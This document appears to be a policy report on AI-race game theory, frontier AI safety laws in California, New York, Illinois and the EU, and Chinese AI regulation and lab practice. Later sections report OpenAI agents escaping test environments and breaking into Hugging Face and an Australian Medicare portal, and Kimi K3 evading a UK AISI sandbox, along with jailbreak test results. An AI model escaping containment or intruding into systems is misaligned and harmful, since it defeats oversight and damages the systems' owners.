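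Against a careful rival, accelerating raises a country's expected prize by (0.5 − x)(A − B). If this gain is larger than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, they are in a stag hunt, which the report calls a coordination game. With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, the gain is 2, and a country's expected payoffs are:

| | Danger c = 1 (prisoner's dilemma) | Danger c = 3 (stag hunt) |
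|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 6 | 6 |
| It accelerates, the rival is careful | 7 | 5 |
| It is careful, the rival accelerates | 3 | 1 |
| Both accelerate | 5 | 3 |

When c is 1, a country does better to accelerate whether its rival is careful (7 against 6) or accelerates (5 against 3). When c is 3, a country facing a careful rival does better to be careful too (6 against 5).

The two games need different policies. In a stag hunt, each government will hold back if it is sure the other will, so a promise that both can check will hold without penalties. In a prisoner's dilemma the same promise fails, because a country that is certain of its rival's restraint still gains by accelerating. For the promise to hold, the payoffs have to change, for example through a penalty for cheating or a smaller prize for coming first. A government that mistakes a stag hunt for a prisoner's dilemma and announces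 it will race no matter what gives its rival a good reason to race.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, gives a rule for how much danger turns the race from a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Let q be the chance that the winner loses control of a superintelligence, W the value of winning and D the harm of a disaster. If the rival has paused, building is worthwhile only when (1 − q)W > qD, that is, when q < W/(W + D). The game therefore becomes a stag hunt at q = 50% if disaster is as bad as winning is good, and at 10% if disaster is nine times as bad. The post was a reply to a writer, Hunter Ash, who had claimed that mutual restraint makes sense only if the risk is "well north of 50%".

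A commenter on the post objected that a leader who expects AI to bring an almost endless life might value winning as much as he fears disaster. That would raise the threshold back towards one half.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues, more pessimistically, that a catastrophe which hits everyone cancels out of each player's comparison, so fear of being beaten drives the race however bad the catastrophe is. With the RAND numbers, this is right if the rival is going to accelerate anyway. Accelerating is then better by 2 whether c is 1 or 3, because the country bears the danger even if it holds back. Danger alone can't stop a race that each side expects the other to continue, but it can make a pause stable once both sides expect one.

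The two countries also have to agree about the danger. If one government believes that c is 1 and the other believes it is 3, the first will accelerate whatever the other does. The second, knowing this, will accelerate too, though it would much rather that neither did. Evidence of danger therefore does little good if it persuades only the more cautious side.

Abraham and colleagues also model countries that choose repeatedly and earn ordinary income from AI until AGI arrives. These countries can sustain restraint even in a prisoner's dilemma, provided that careful development earns enough more than rushing. In the example with c = 1, the extra income per round must exceed 0.11 if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, and 1 if it has a 50% chance. An agreement therefore gets harder to keep as AGI appears closer.

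Katzke and Futerman apply the distinction to superintelligence and call the race a "trust dilemma", another name for a stag hunt. They argue that a country could defeat its own purpose by racing. Racers assume that the winner could use its system to overpower every other military. This would require the system to improve too fast for rivals to catch up. Such fast improvement is also when its makers are most likely to lose control of it, and the system could then overpower them too. If they did keep control, the few people in charge would hold more power at home than democratic checks could contain. A rival might also attack before the project is finished.

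This reply is strong against anyone who thinks superintelligence would settle everything at once, but weaker against people who expect a series of smaller advantages. They have less reason to fear a sudden loss of control, so c is lower, and the race may again be a prisoner's dilemma.

### When one side is ahead

The RAND model treats the countries as equals, but *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives one of them a lead. Each state either pauses or races towards superintelligence, and a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. In the winner-takes-all version, a safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 0 and a catastrophe −C.

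With two equal states and little uncertainty about what it takes to win, the formulas predict a race when C is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and about 8.9, the states are in a stag hunt. Above 8.9, each would pause even if the other raced. Making victory less valuable relative to defeat shrinks the range of C that leads to a race. If the loser keeps 30% of the value of a win, the lower threshold falls from 1.6 to 0.8.

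If the leader has an 88% chance of winning when both make the same choice, it will pause on its own once C passes about 1.4, because it expects to win anyway and has more to lose from a catastrophe. The follower keeps racing against a paused leader until C reaches about 3.6. Between those values the leader pauses and the follower races, which the paper calls "subversion". Above 3.6 both pause, and neither has to trust the other. A lead makes the leader more willing to pause, but it also gives the follower more reason to exploit the pause. Amodei's pacing proposal would run into this problem if Beijing feared loss of control much less than Washington did. Two of the paper's seven authors have ties to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, but readers can check the paper's algebra themselves.

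Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model a race with no finish line, in which two firms can speed up, slow down or stop at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, a fraction of the firms' top speed, and danger arises only when the more capable firm gets ahead of safety knowledge. A disaster ends both firms' profits. Until then, each firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's.

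Whether firms race or pace themselves depends on the hazard, the rate at which disaster threatens firms that race. If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), only racing is stable. Between that value and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are stable. Above (1 − g)α, only pacing is stable. With α = 2 and β = 1, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1 if safety advances at half the firms' top speed (g = 0.5), but 0.1 and 0.2 if it advances at nine tenths of that speed (g = 0.9).

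Faster safety research therefore makes restraint easier in Fudenberg and Koh's model, since it lets a careful firm move faster and the firm gives up less by being careful. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford and his co-authors, faster safety research could backfire because it makes deploying a system now less dangerous, which tempts states to deploy.

In their pacing equilibrium, the leader slows down or stops while the follower keeps going at full speed, and the two advance together once they are level. The leader therefore loses its lead, which is a drawback for a government that wants to stay ahead.

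Secrecy makes pacing more fragile. If firms can hide new capabilities until they release them, in part of the middle range pacing lasts only when the delay is short, because a firm that cheats for longer builds a larger lead before its rival reacts. The 2013 model found the opposite, that ignorance is safest, but its teams choose once and can't respond to what they see. When firms can respond, watching a rival lets them slow down without being exploited.

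### The nearest rival may be at home

The Δ in the first model is the gap between the two best teams, whatever country they are in. The best AI models have all been American, so a leading American laboratory's nearest competitor is usually another American laboratory. If those two are almost level, an eight-month national lead over China does not improve safety by itself. For that, a government also has to keep its own companies from cutting safety to compete with one another.

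*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three competing laboratories as AI goes from automating software engineering for AI research to surpassing the best human scientists. If the laboratories race, this transition takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they are all held to a common limit on the share of computing power that goes into making models more capable, it takes 69 months and the chance falls to about 4%. A laboratory that slows down alone achieves much less, because its rivals slow down only partly.

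The model also treats speed and safety effort separately. If every laboratory had to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety research but could still race, the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54%. Gan applies this point to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed, so in the model it doesn't slow the race.

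Gan took the figures of 18 months and 75% as inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set the strength of competition so that the laboratories would choose to race at that speed. The model therefore estimates what a common rule would change if real laboratories moved that fast, but it is not evidence that they will. It also does not include a foreign rival. The rule adds 51 months, more than six times CAISI's estimate of the American lead, so a purely domestic rule would give up that lead unless something also held Chinese developers back.

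Gan found that laboratories could also reach the slower pace if they all published their research findings immediately, so that none could get ahead. But foreign rivals could read those findings too.

### How far the assumptions hold

In most of these models, one developer wins and only the winner's precautions matter. In reality, developers that fall behind keep going. If a certain level of capability is dangerous, a Chinese laboratory that reaches it eight months after an American one can still cause the accident that the American one avoided. Emery-Xu and colleagues tested a version in which the loser also affects safety, and found that the race becomes more dangerous the more the loser's precautions matter relative to the winner's. A lead gives the leader time to make its own system safer, but it protects against the follower's system only if the leader uses the time to build defences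 or share what it has learned about safety.

The models also assume that safety precautions slow a developer down, in the first model at a rate of one for one. How much they do so in practice would have to be measured, but there are reasons to think that carelessness can also cause delays. Abraham and colleagues note that small accidents could provoke a public backlash and stall a developer that rushes. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) includes the possibility that customers find out a developer has ignored safety and drop its products.

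Competition can even increase spending on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models companies that build competing products on one provider's language model. Competition generally leads these companies to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits, but the provider may invest too little because it doesn't collect the full value of a safer model. These results concern harms such as toxic output and misinformation, which customers can notice and punish. Companies don't lose customers over a catastrophe that has never happened, so the findings are less reassuring about the risks in the racing models.

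Most of the models assume that an accident hurts everyone, but a large enough prize can lead developers to cut safety even when an accident ruins only the careless one. In the game in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), an unsafe step is 1.5 times as fast as a safe one, and a disaster wipes out only the company that took the risk. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development* analyzes a similar game in which each company must be either always safe or always unsafe. Only unsafe play is stable if an always-unsafe company has less than about a 52% chance of disaster. Between about 52% and 92%, either unsafe play or mutual safety can be stable, and above that only mutual safety is.

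The main results of *Safety Not Guaranteed* also hold when a disaster harms only the careless state. One motive for racing disappears in that case, because a country no longer has to deploy first to stop a reckless rival from causing a disaster that harms both.

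## How much time safety rules cost developers

A safety rule delays a model only if the developer has to do something before training or release that it wouldn't have done anyway. Reports due afterwards take staff time but don't delay the model. Three American states and the European Union now have binding rules for frontier developers, but only the EU's rules require much before release.

### What developers must do before release

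California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 phases in during 2027 and 2028. All three laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and put their heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They target catastrophic risks, such as an AI-assisted attack that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for the most advanced general-purpose models, and developers can show compliance by following a code of practice.

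| Rules | Due by release | Due afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Published safety framework; report summarising risk assessments | Incident reports within 15 days; quarterly summaries of risks from internal use; yearly framework review |
| New York, RAISE Act | As in California, plus a filed disclosure statement and a share of the regulator's costs | As in California, but incident reports within 72 hours |
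| Illinois, SB 315 | Report summarising risk assessments; disclosure statement and fee; framework from 2028 | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |
| EU AI Act, under the code | Full risk assessment; a finding that the risks are acceptable; usually outside testing; report to the regulator | Monitoring; incident reports within two to 15 days; updated report at least every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions |

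The main Californian duties are in the State of California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. The developer must publish its report "before, or concurrently with" the model's release, and no official has to approve it. The report can be part of the system card, a document on capabilities and risks that large developers usually publish with a new model anyway. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures. Developers only have to explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. The legislature acknowledged in the bill's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily.

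SB 53 turns developers' voluntary safety frameworks into obligations. If a company's framework promises six weeks of testing before release, the company has to do it. The delay the law causes therefore depends largely on what the developer has promised, which gives a developer in a hurry a reason to promise less.

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* comes closer to a licence, because a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. But the statement contains only names, addresses, major owners and contact details, and the company renews it every two years or when those details change. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has a similar filing requirement from January 2027.

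Illinois is the only one of the three to require independent audits (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). An auditor checks once a year whether the company has met its obligations, including following its own framework. The company doesn't have to wait for the audit to release a model.

EU rules can delay a model's release. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires a developer to identify and analyse a model's serious risks, and decide whether they are acceptable, before putting it on the European market. The developer must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. If the risks are too high, the developer must reduce them and repeat the assessment before proceeding, and the code sets no limit on how long this may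 take.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that these requirements go far beyond current industry practice. But developers decide for themselves whether to release a model, without advance approval from the EU's AI Office. The office can accept the full report up to 15 business days after release if the developer is acting in good faith and supplies an interim version. The code also exempts models from outside testing if they are no more dangerous than one already assessed. The full burden therefore falls on models that advance the frontier, which matter most to a country's lead.

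Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused in 2025. A developer that doesn't sign must still comply with the AI Act and show it in some other way. According to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), the duties have applied since August 2025, but the AI Office can enforce them only from 2026 for new models and from 2027 for older ones.

### From weeks of testing to months of lead

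None of these laws comes with an estimate of the delay in months. The EU code comes closest, since it suggests giving evaluators at least 20 business days, or four weeks, for most risks and testing methods. If a developer waits until a model is finished and then tests for all four listed risks in parallel, this delays release by about a month. Testing for one risk after another would take 16 weeks. Developers can shorten the wait by testing early versions during training, finding outside evaluators in advance and reusing old assessments that still apply.

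The law adds even less delay if the company would have tested anyway. Anthropic's staff had a version of Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks before its launch, so four weeks of testing could have fitted into that time. scaling01 suggests that America's lead is perhaps another month longer than it appears because its developers spend longer on safety testing. That is close to the four-week figure, but it is a guess, and much of that testing is voluntary.

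A delay to every generation of models eventually eliminates a country's lead only if it also holds up work on the next generation. Suppose a country leads by eight months, its developers release a new generation every six months, and safety rules delay each release by four weeks. If work on the next generation continues during the delay, every model comes out four weeks late, and the lead in released models falls to about seven months and stays there. If developers can't start on the next generation until the current one passes its tests, the delays add up and the lead is gone after nine generations, or about five years, assuming the rival loses no time.

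The state laws are closer to the first case, since most of their duties apply at release and training can continue. The EU code also covers development, and a developer that finds an unacceptable risk may have to stop work on the model. For an ordinary release, though, the code affects when Europeans get the model, and the company can meanwhile sell it elsewhere and use it in its own research. Rules that limit training directly, such as the speed limits Amodei has proposed, could delay developers much more.

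Testing can also slow development indirectly by taking chips and skilled staff away from research. The laws include no figures for this effect, but their fines give some idea of the cost in money. New York's maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, or 0.2% and 0.6% of annual revenue for a company that only just counts as large. A leading developer could easily pay that. If a few weeks' head start were worth more than the fine, a company might choose to break its own framework, so the law may produce less delay and less safety than you would expect from its text.

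### Delays that no law required

These laws did not cause the longest safety delays of 2026. In April, Anthropic limited Mythos Preview, because of its hacking ability, to selected organisations that could use it to secure their software. In June, it released a model of the same class to the general public with added safeguards. Most customers therefore waited about two months, but Anthropic had the model throughout, so the restriction postponed sales without necessarily slowing research.

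In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead for its mission. He does not quantify the loss there, and as chief executive of a company that markets itself as safety-focused, he has a reason to emphasize such sacrifices. Still, if Anthropic made them and stayed at the frontier, a few weeks of required testing would probably not cause it to fall behind.

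OpenAI lost development time after its AI agents escaped from their test environments over the summer. The agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and into a non-public Medicare statistics portal in Australia. OpenAI paused training and in late September scrapped the release of a new model. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that such setbacks cause delays of "weeks to months". The reports that state laws require at release would have come too late to prevent the escapes, which happened during testing. A developer's framework must also cover the risks of using its models internally, but the developer's summaries to the state can be three months apart.

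Parrack argues that a steadier pace might avoid enough of these setbacks that developers lose no time overall. Extra safety work on a model saves time on average if it takes less time than the length of a forced pause multiplied by the reduction in the chance of one. If a pause lasts 12 weeks, four weeks of work must lower that chance by just over 33 percentage points to save time, and one week of work must lower it by just over 8.

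OpenAI's case suggests that the quicker kind of safety work is worthwhile. Securing a test environment is well understood, and doing it before running the agents would probably have taken less time than investigating break-ins and notifying more than 100 organisations. But Parrack's total also includes failed training runs, which safety work might not have prevented. Some of the work done during the pauses would also have been necessary anyway, so not all of that time was lost.

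One company's delays also do not show how much of its lead a country would lose under a national rule. While OpenAI was paused, Anthropic and Google could keep advancing, so the American lead over China did not have to shrink by the length of the pause. A law that made every American laboratory wait at once would remove that protection.

### Do developers leave, or withhold products?

Moving abroad would not free a developer from any of these rules. The state laws cover any developer whose models are accessible to users in California, New York or Illinois, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The AI Act likewise applies to companies anywhere that put AI on the EU market, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains. A company would have to give up those customers to escape the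 rules, so whether companies withhold products is a better sign of the rules' effect than whether they move their headquarters.

Europeans have often had to wait for AI products, but the best-known delays involved privacy or competition law rather than safety rules. Italy's privacy regulator kept ChatGPT out of the country for about four weeks in April 2023. Google launched its Bard chatbot in the EU two months later than in most of the world, after Ireland's privacy regulator raised questions. Meta held back its AI assistant in Europe from mid-2024 until March 2025 after the same regulator objected to its plan to train on users' posts. Apple blamed EU competition law when it withheld its Apple Intelligence features, which reached European iPhones about five months after American ones.

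All four delays ended before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. They show that companies will hold products back from a market of about 450 million people when its rules are costly or unclear, but not that frontier safety rules have this effect. A better test would be whether new frontier models reach Europe later now that the AI Office can enforce the Act's duties for these models, though it has had that power for only a few months.

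Research on investment has a similar limitation. The economists Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman found that European technology firms raised less venture capital, relative to American ones, after the EU's general privacy law took effect in 2018. That law covers almost every business that handles personal data, including the smallest start-ups. The American frontier laws exempt companies below $500 million in revenue from most of their duties, so they should discourage new firms much less. The study is therefore better evidence of how broad regulation affects a technology sector than of how a testing rule affects a few very large developers.

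### Rules loosened for fear of falling behind

Lawmakers have already weakened or postponed rules because of worries about competitiveness, though they have often given other reasons too. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have done far more than SB 53 to delay models. According to the California State Assembly, developers would have needed safety protocols and a shutdown capability before training a model, then a risk assessment and safeguards, subject to outside audit, before releasing it. The bill would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Opponents had invoked China, but Governor Newsom said he objected because the bill singled out large models regardless of how people used them.

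An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required yearly audits from 2030, according to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), but the final law does not include that requirement.

New York followed a similar path. The RAISE Act that Governor Hochul signed in December 2025 barred developers from deploying models that "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to DLA Piper (2025). She had already agreed with legislators to amend it, and the version she signed in March 2026 replaced the ban with duties like California's. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the original imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Her objection is reasonable, since the ban depended on the word "unreasonable", but the legislature could have kept the ban and defined the risk more precisely.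 Illinois, by contrast, adopted the audits that California had dropped in July 2026.

The Trump administration wants a single federal policy in place of state laws, arguing that a patchwork of state rules would hold American companies back in competing with China. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and the New York amendment and the Illinois act both came after the order.

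State laws on frontier safety are so far quite uniform. The three states use the same thresholds and require nearly the same reports, and a company can meet the different deadlines by following the strictest. All three laws also let developers report incidents under an equivalent federal standard, if one exists. In November 2026, Amodei was still offering only an early outline of possible federal frontier legislation. The complaint about a patchwork of state laws would become stronger if more states passed conflicting laws.

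Mondaq's *Recent Amendments to the EU AI Act* describes sustained pressure from industry leaders, who argued that the AI Act was making Europe less competitive with the United States and China. In the summer of 2026 the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that helps decide whom to hire. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* announcement presented this as a step towards "a more competitive European Union". Rules for stand-alone systems, due in August 2026, will now apply from December 2027, and rules for AI built into products will apply from August 2028.

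The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives a more practical reason for the delay. The technical standards that companies needed to comply were late, as were the national bodies meant to assess the systems, and this made the burden "heavier than expected". On this account, much of the problem was the EU's own failure to prepare, and enforcing the rules on time would have penalised companies for it. The delay leaves people such as job applicants without the new protections for another 16 months.

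The postponement does little for Europe's position at the frontier. The amendments leave the duties for general-purpose models in place, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes. Those duties are the rules most likely to delay a frontier model, and they apply to American and Chinese developers that sell in Europe as well as to Mistral. The postponement may make it easier for European companies to sell and use AI in hiring or medicine, which could matter for productivity.

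Britain's Labour Party pledged in its 2024 manifesto to set binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, but by the end of 2025 its government had introduced no bill. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers were delaying to stay in step with the Trump administration and feared that regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. Britain's AI Security Institute can still test models with the developers' cooperation, but without a law it cannot require testing if a company in a hurry refuses.

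## What constraints Chinese and other foreign developers work under

A Chinese company needs government approval before it can offer a chatbot to the public at home, which no American law requires. But officials mainly check what the chatbot says, and hardly check whether the model could help someone attack a power grid or could act outside its developer's control. The case for loosening safety rules rests on the assumption that foreign rivals work under fewer of them, and for China that assumption is partly wrong.

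### How a Chinese chatbot gets approved

China has no general AI law. Chatbots come under the Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, which White & Case's *AI Watch Global Regulatory Tracker China* calls the country's first specific regulation of such services. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, runs the approval process, which works roughly like this:

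1. The developer checks its training data and tests its model's answers against a technical standard.
2. It sends the results to the CAC's provincial office, along with its test questions and its list of blocked keywords. Officials there try out the model themselves.
3. The CAC's national office reviews the file and, if satisfied, adds the model to a public register. The developer files a description of its algorithm separately.
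4. Once the service is running, the developer has to label AI-generated content, with a notice that users can see and a hidden mark in the file's data. This duty dates from September 2025.

The 2024 version of the standard lists 31 risks. Eight come under violations of "core socialist values", which include inciting subversion and harming the country's image, but also terrorism and pornography. The other 23 cover discrimination, unfair business practices, breaches of privacy and other rights, and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. The developer needs at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of a sample of answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions. It may refuse no more than 5% of a set of permitted questions about subjects such as China's history and political system, so it can't pass by avoiding politics altogether.

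None of the 31 items measures dangerous capabilities, so a model that declines to discuss the Tiananmen protests but writes working attack code could pass. The 2024 document tells developers to watch for models that deceive people, copy themselves or help make weapons, but it sets no test or pass mark for these behaviors.

The Interim Measures also exempt research and any service that the Chinese public can't use. A company can therefore train a model and use it in its own laboratory without seeking permission. California law is slightly stricter. It requires large developers to submit summaries of the risks from internal use to the state government.

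One developer told the Financial Times in 2024 that approval took months and that its first attempt failed without a clear reason. Established companies now release new versions so often that they can hardly be waiting that long for each one. The CAC does enforce its rules on content and registration, and in a spring 2025 campaign it acted against more than 3,500 AI products.

Beijing has also softened rules that would have held its companies back. An early draft of the Interim Measures required all training data to comply with the state's information controls. According to The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules*, this would have delayed new Chinese models by months, because developers relied on data from the wider internet. Officials dropped the strictest wording. In 2026 they also relaxed several requirements in a regulation on AI companions, while tightening protection for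 children, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* by Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety.

### Official guidance on loss of control

Chinese regulators have addressed the risk of losing control of AI, but mostly in non-binding documents. The Cyberspace Administration of China has overseen three versions of an AI Safety Governance Framework. The first, from September 2024, said that future AI might obtain outside resources, replicate itself and compete with humans for control. A year later, the second added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The third, from September 2026, warns of a self-accelerating trend in AI, according to Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026).

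The second framework contains more than 30 measures for different stages of a model's life. One is the ability to roll back to an earlier version if something goes wrong, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) welcomed the added detail but found many of the countermeasures weak. The framework covers political content, the misuse of open models and loss of control together, so companies can't tell from it which of these would get them into trouble.

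Under China's May 2026 guidelines on AI agents, developers should improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour, and final decisions should be left to the user. China's standards allow but don't require developers to commission outside safety assessments. The revised Cybersecurity Law has a new clause on AI, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* found no new binding duties in it.

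One state-affiliated think tank gave the risk of losing control of AI a medium-to-low priority because it considered the danger unlikely in the near term, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. A state-led safety benchmark for large models deals with everyday failures such as data leaks and invented facts, according to Chen's *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (2026).

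### What Chinese laboratories do about severe risks

Because there is so little law on the subject, safety depends largely on what the companies choose to do. In December 2024, 17 of them, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.AI, signed voluntary commitments to set up safety teams and test their models for dangers (Concordia AI, *AI Safety in China #19*, 2025). These commitments are much less detailed than the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which list specific dangerous capabilities and the steps the company will take if a model reaches them.

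The Future of Life Institute has experts grade companies on safety. In December 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Z.AI received a D, and DeepSeek and Alibaba a D−. But two other American companies also received low grades, xAI a D and Meta a D−, so these grades separate three American companies from all the others graded.

The gap is wider in tests of whether models refuse harmful requests. In September 2025, CAISI tested models using a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get past a model's safeguards. With it, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

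Moonshot's Kimi K3 did poorly too. UK AISI and CAISI found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits (working attacks on software flaws) or carry out offensive cyber operations. The American models ran with their safeguards off, so the tests did not compare refusals, but they do show that an ordinary Kimi K3 user could get help that the public versions of the American models are set up to withhold. The two governments published their findings on 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the model's weights, but neither had the power to delay the release. Once the weights were public, users could remove any safeguards the model had.

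In October, Moonshot tried another method with Kimi K3.1 Pro, removing cyber-related material from the training data and practice tasks so that the model would have less hacking ability to misuse. On the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the changes, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). It therefore failed twice as often as that version, though it still did better than its predecessor. Moonshot says it aims not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". While American closed models are well ahead, Moonshot's open models can become much better at hacking and still meet that aim.

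Other Chinese developers have become more cautious in some ways and less cautious in others. ByteDance set up a new safety department, and Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages, according to the headlines of Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that Chinese laboratories were tuning open-weight models for cyber tasks while some American ones slowed their releases. Z.AI presents this work as defensive and says its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws. After OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July, Hugging Face used an open Z.AI model to analyse the intrusion because the more tightly restricted American models were less useful.

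Neither Chinese nor American laboratories can reliably contain their models. In August, the Chinese model Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. OpenAI's agents had similarly escaped from their own test environment. Concordia AI's tests in early 2026 found that safeguards against misuse were improving, but protection against loss of control had stagnated.

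### Signs of change in Beijing

Chinese leaders have also begun to talk about losing control of AI. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* quotes a July 2026 speech in which President Xi Jinping said that AI must always remain under human control. DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* calls this his first known reference specifically to the loss-of-control risks of AI, but doubts that he meant the alignment problems that worry Western researchers. In September, the minister of state security called for a comprehensive system to prevent AI risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). His immediate concern was that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos might endanger Chinese infrastructure.

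On 3 November, China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, said it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system. The commission's Wang Ruomeng also said that developers should disclose risks, incidents and vulnerabilities, as the Chinese news site ifeng reported in *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026). These standards could cover training, which the current approval process does not. But Wang promised transition periods to ease the burden on companies, and regulatory sandboxes where they can test products under relaxed rules. The commission gave no date for a law. China's cabinet had promised a draft AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, but left it out of the 2025 plan.

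Two weeks later *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published the essay *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* under the byline Qing Yuan. Qing Yuan (2026) warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraint, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs (2026) in *Trump on superintelligence*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

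The warning takes up one sentence, after passages on deepfakes, attacks on utilities and autonomous weapons. The essay doesn't call for slowing down, and it criticizes unnamed countries for imposing export controls. Some readers take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. Still, Qiushi repeated the warning word for word in an extract on its website on 27 November, so it was hardly a mistake. Beijing has been less receptive to the same warning from abroad. Thorbecke notes that Beijing dismissed some American calls to slow AI as "fearmongering" meant to hold China back.

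Chinese companies have reason to take such signals seriously even without a new law, because officials can summon them. In July 2026, Reuters reported that the Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI to discuss curbing foreign access to their best models. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, says the options went as far as barring public release. In October, China proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and limiting exports of tools that find software flaws. But Xi had also called for more open source. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that the government wants both openness and control and has not yet decided how to balance them.

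### Limits that are not laws

Chinese developers complain more about chips than about regulators. Nearly every AI researcher interviewed in China for a July 2026 Lawfare article said their company lacked enough advanced computing power. Chinese companies also have less money to spend on AI than their American competitors. Chan (2026), in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*, told a House committee that Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft had spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, cites estimates that the four largest American spenders spent at least $350 billion in 2025 and China's main cloud companies spent less than $40 billion. Another estimate puts Chinese spending at $98 billion, in which case the American companies would still have spent more than three times as much.

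These shortages slow Chinese developers without making them more careful. A company with few chips may even be less willing to use them for safety tests. Scarce computing power can also keep a model's training below the threshold at which some safety laws apply. According to Luong, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, one of China's largest models of 2025, took 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations to train. That is under a sixth of the threshold in the American state laws, so they would not cover the model even if Alibaba offered it in California. But it is above the 10²⁵ operations at which the EU presumes a model poses systemic risk. Newer Chinese models are larger, which may bring some of them within the American laws.

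The state's priorities also direct developers away from the riskiest work. Chan testified that Chinese policymakers mainly want AI to improve manufacturing, health care and government services. China has led the development of 78 international AI standards, and 49 of them concern particular applications such as smart cities and factories, according to Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026). Luong leaves open whether China prefers this approach or has adapted to a shortage of chips. If it has adapted, more chips would lead to more frontier research, and no law would prevent it.

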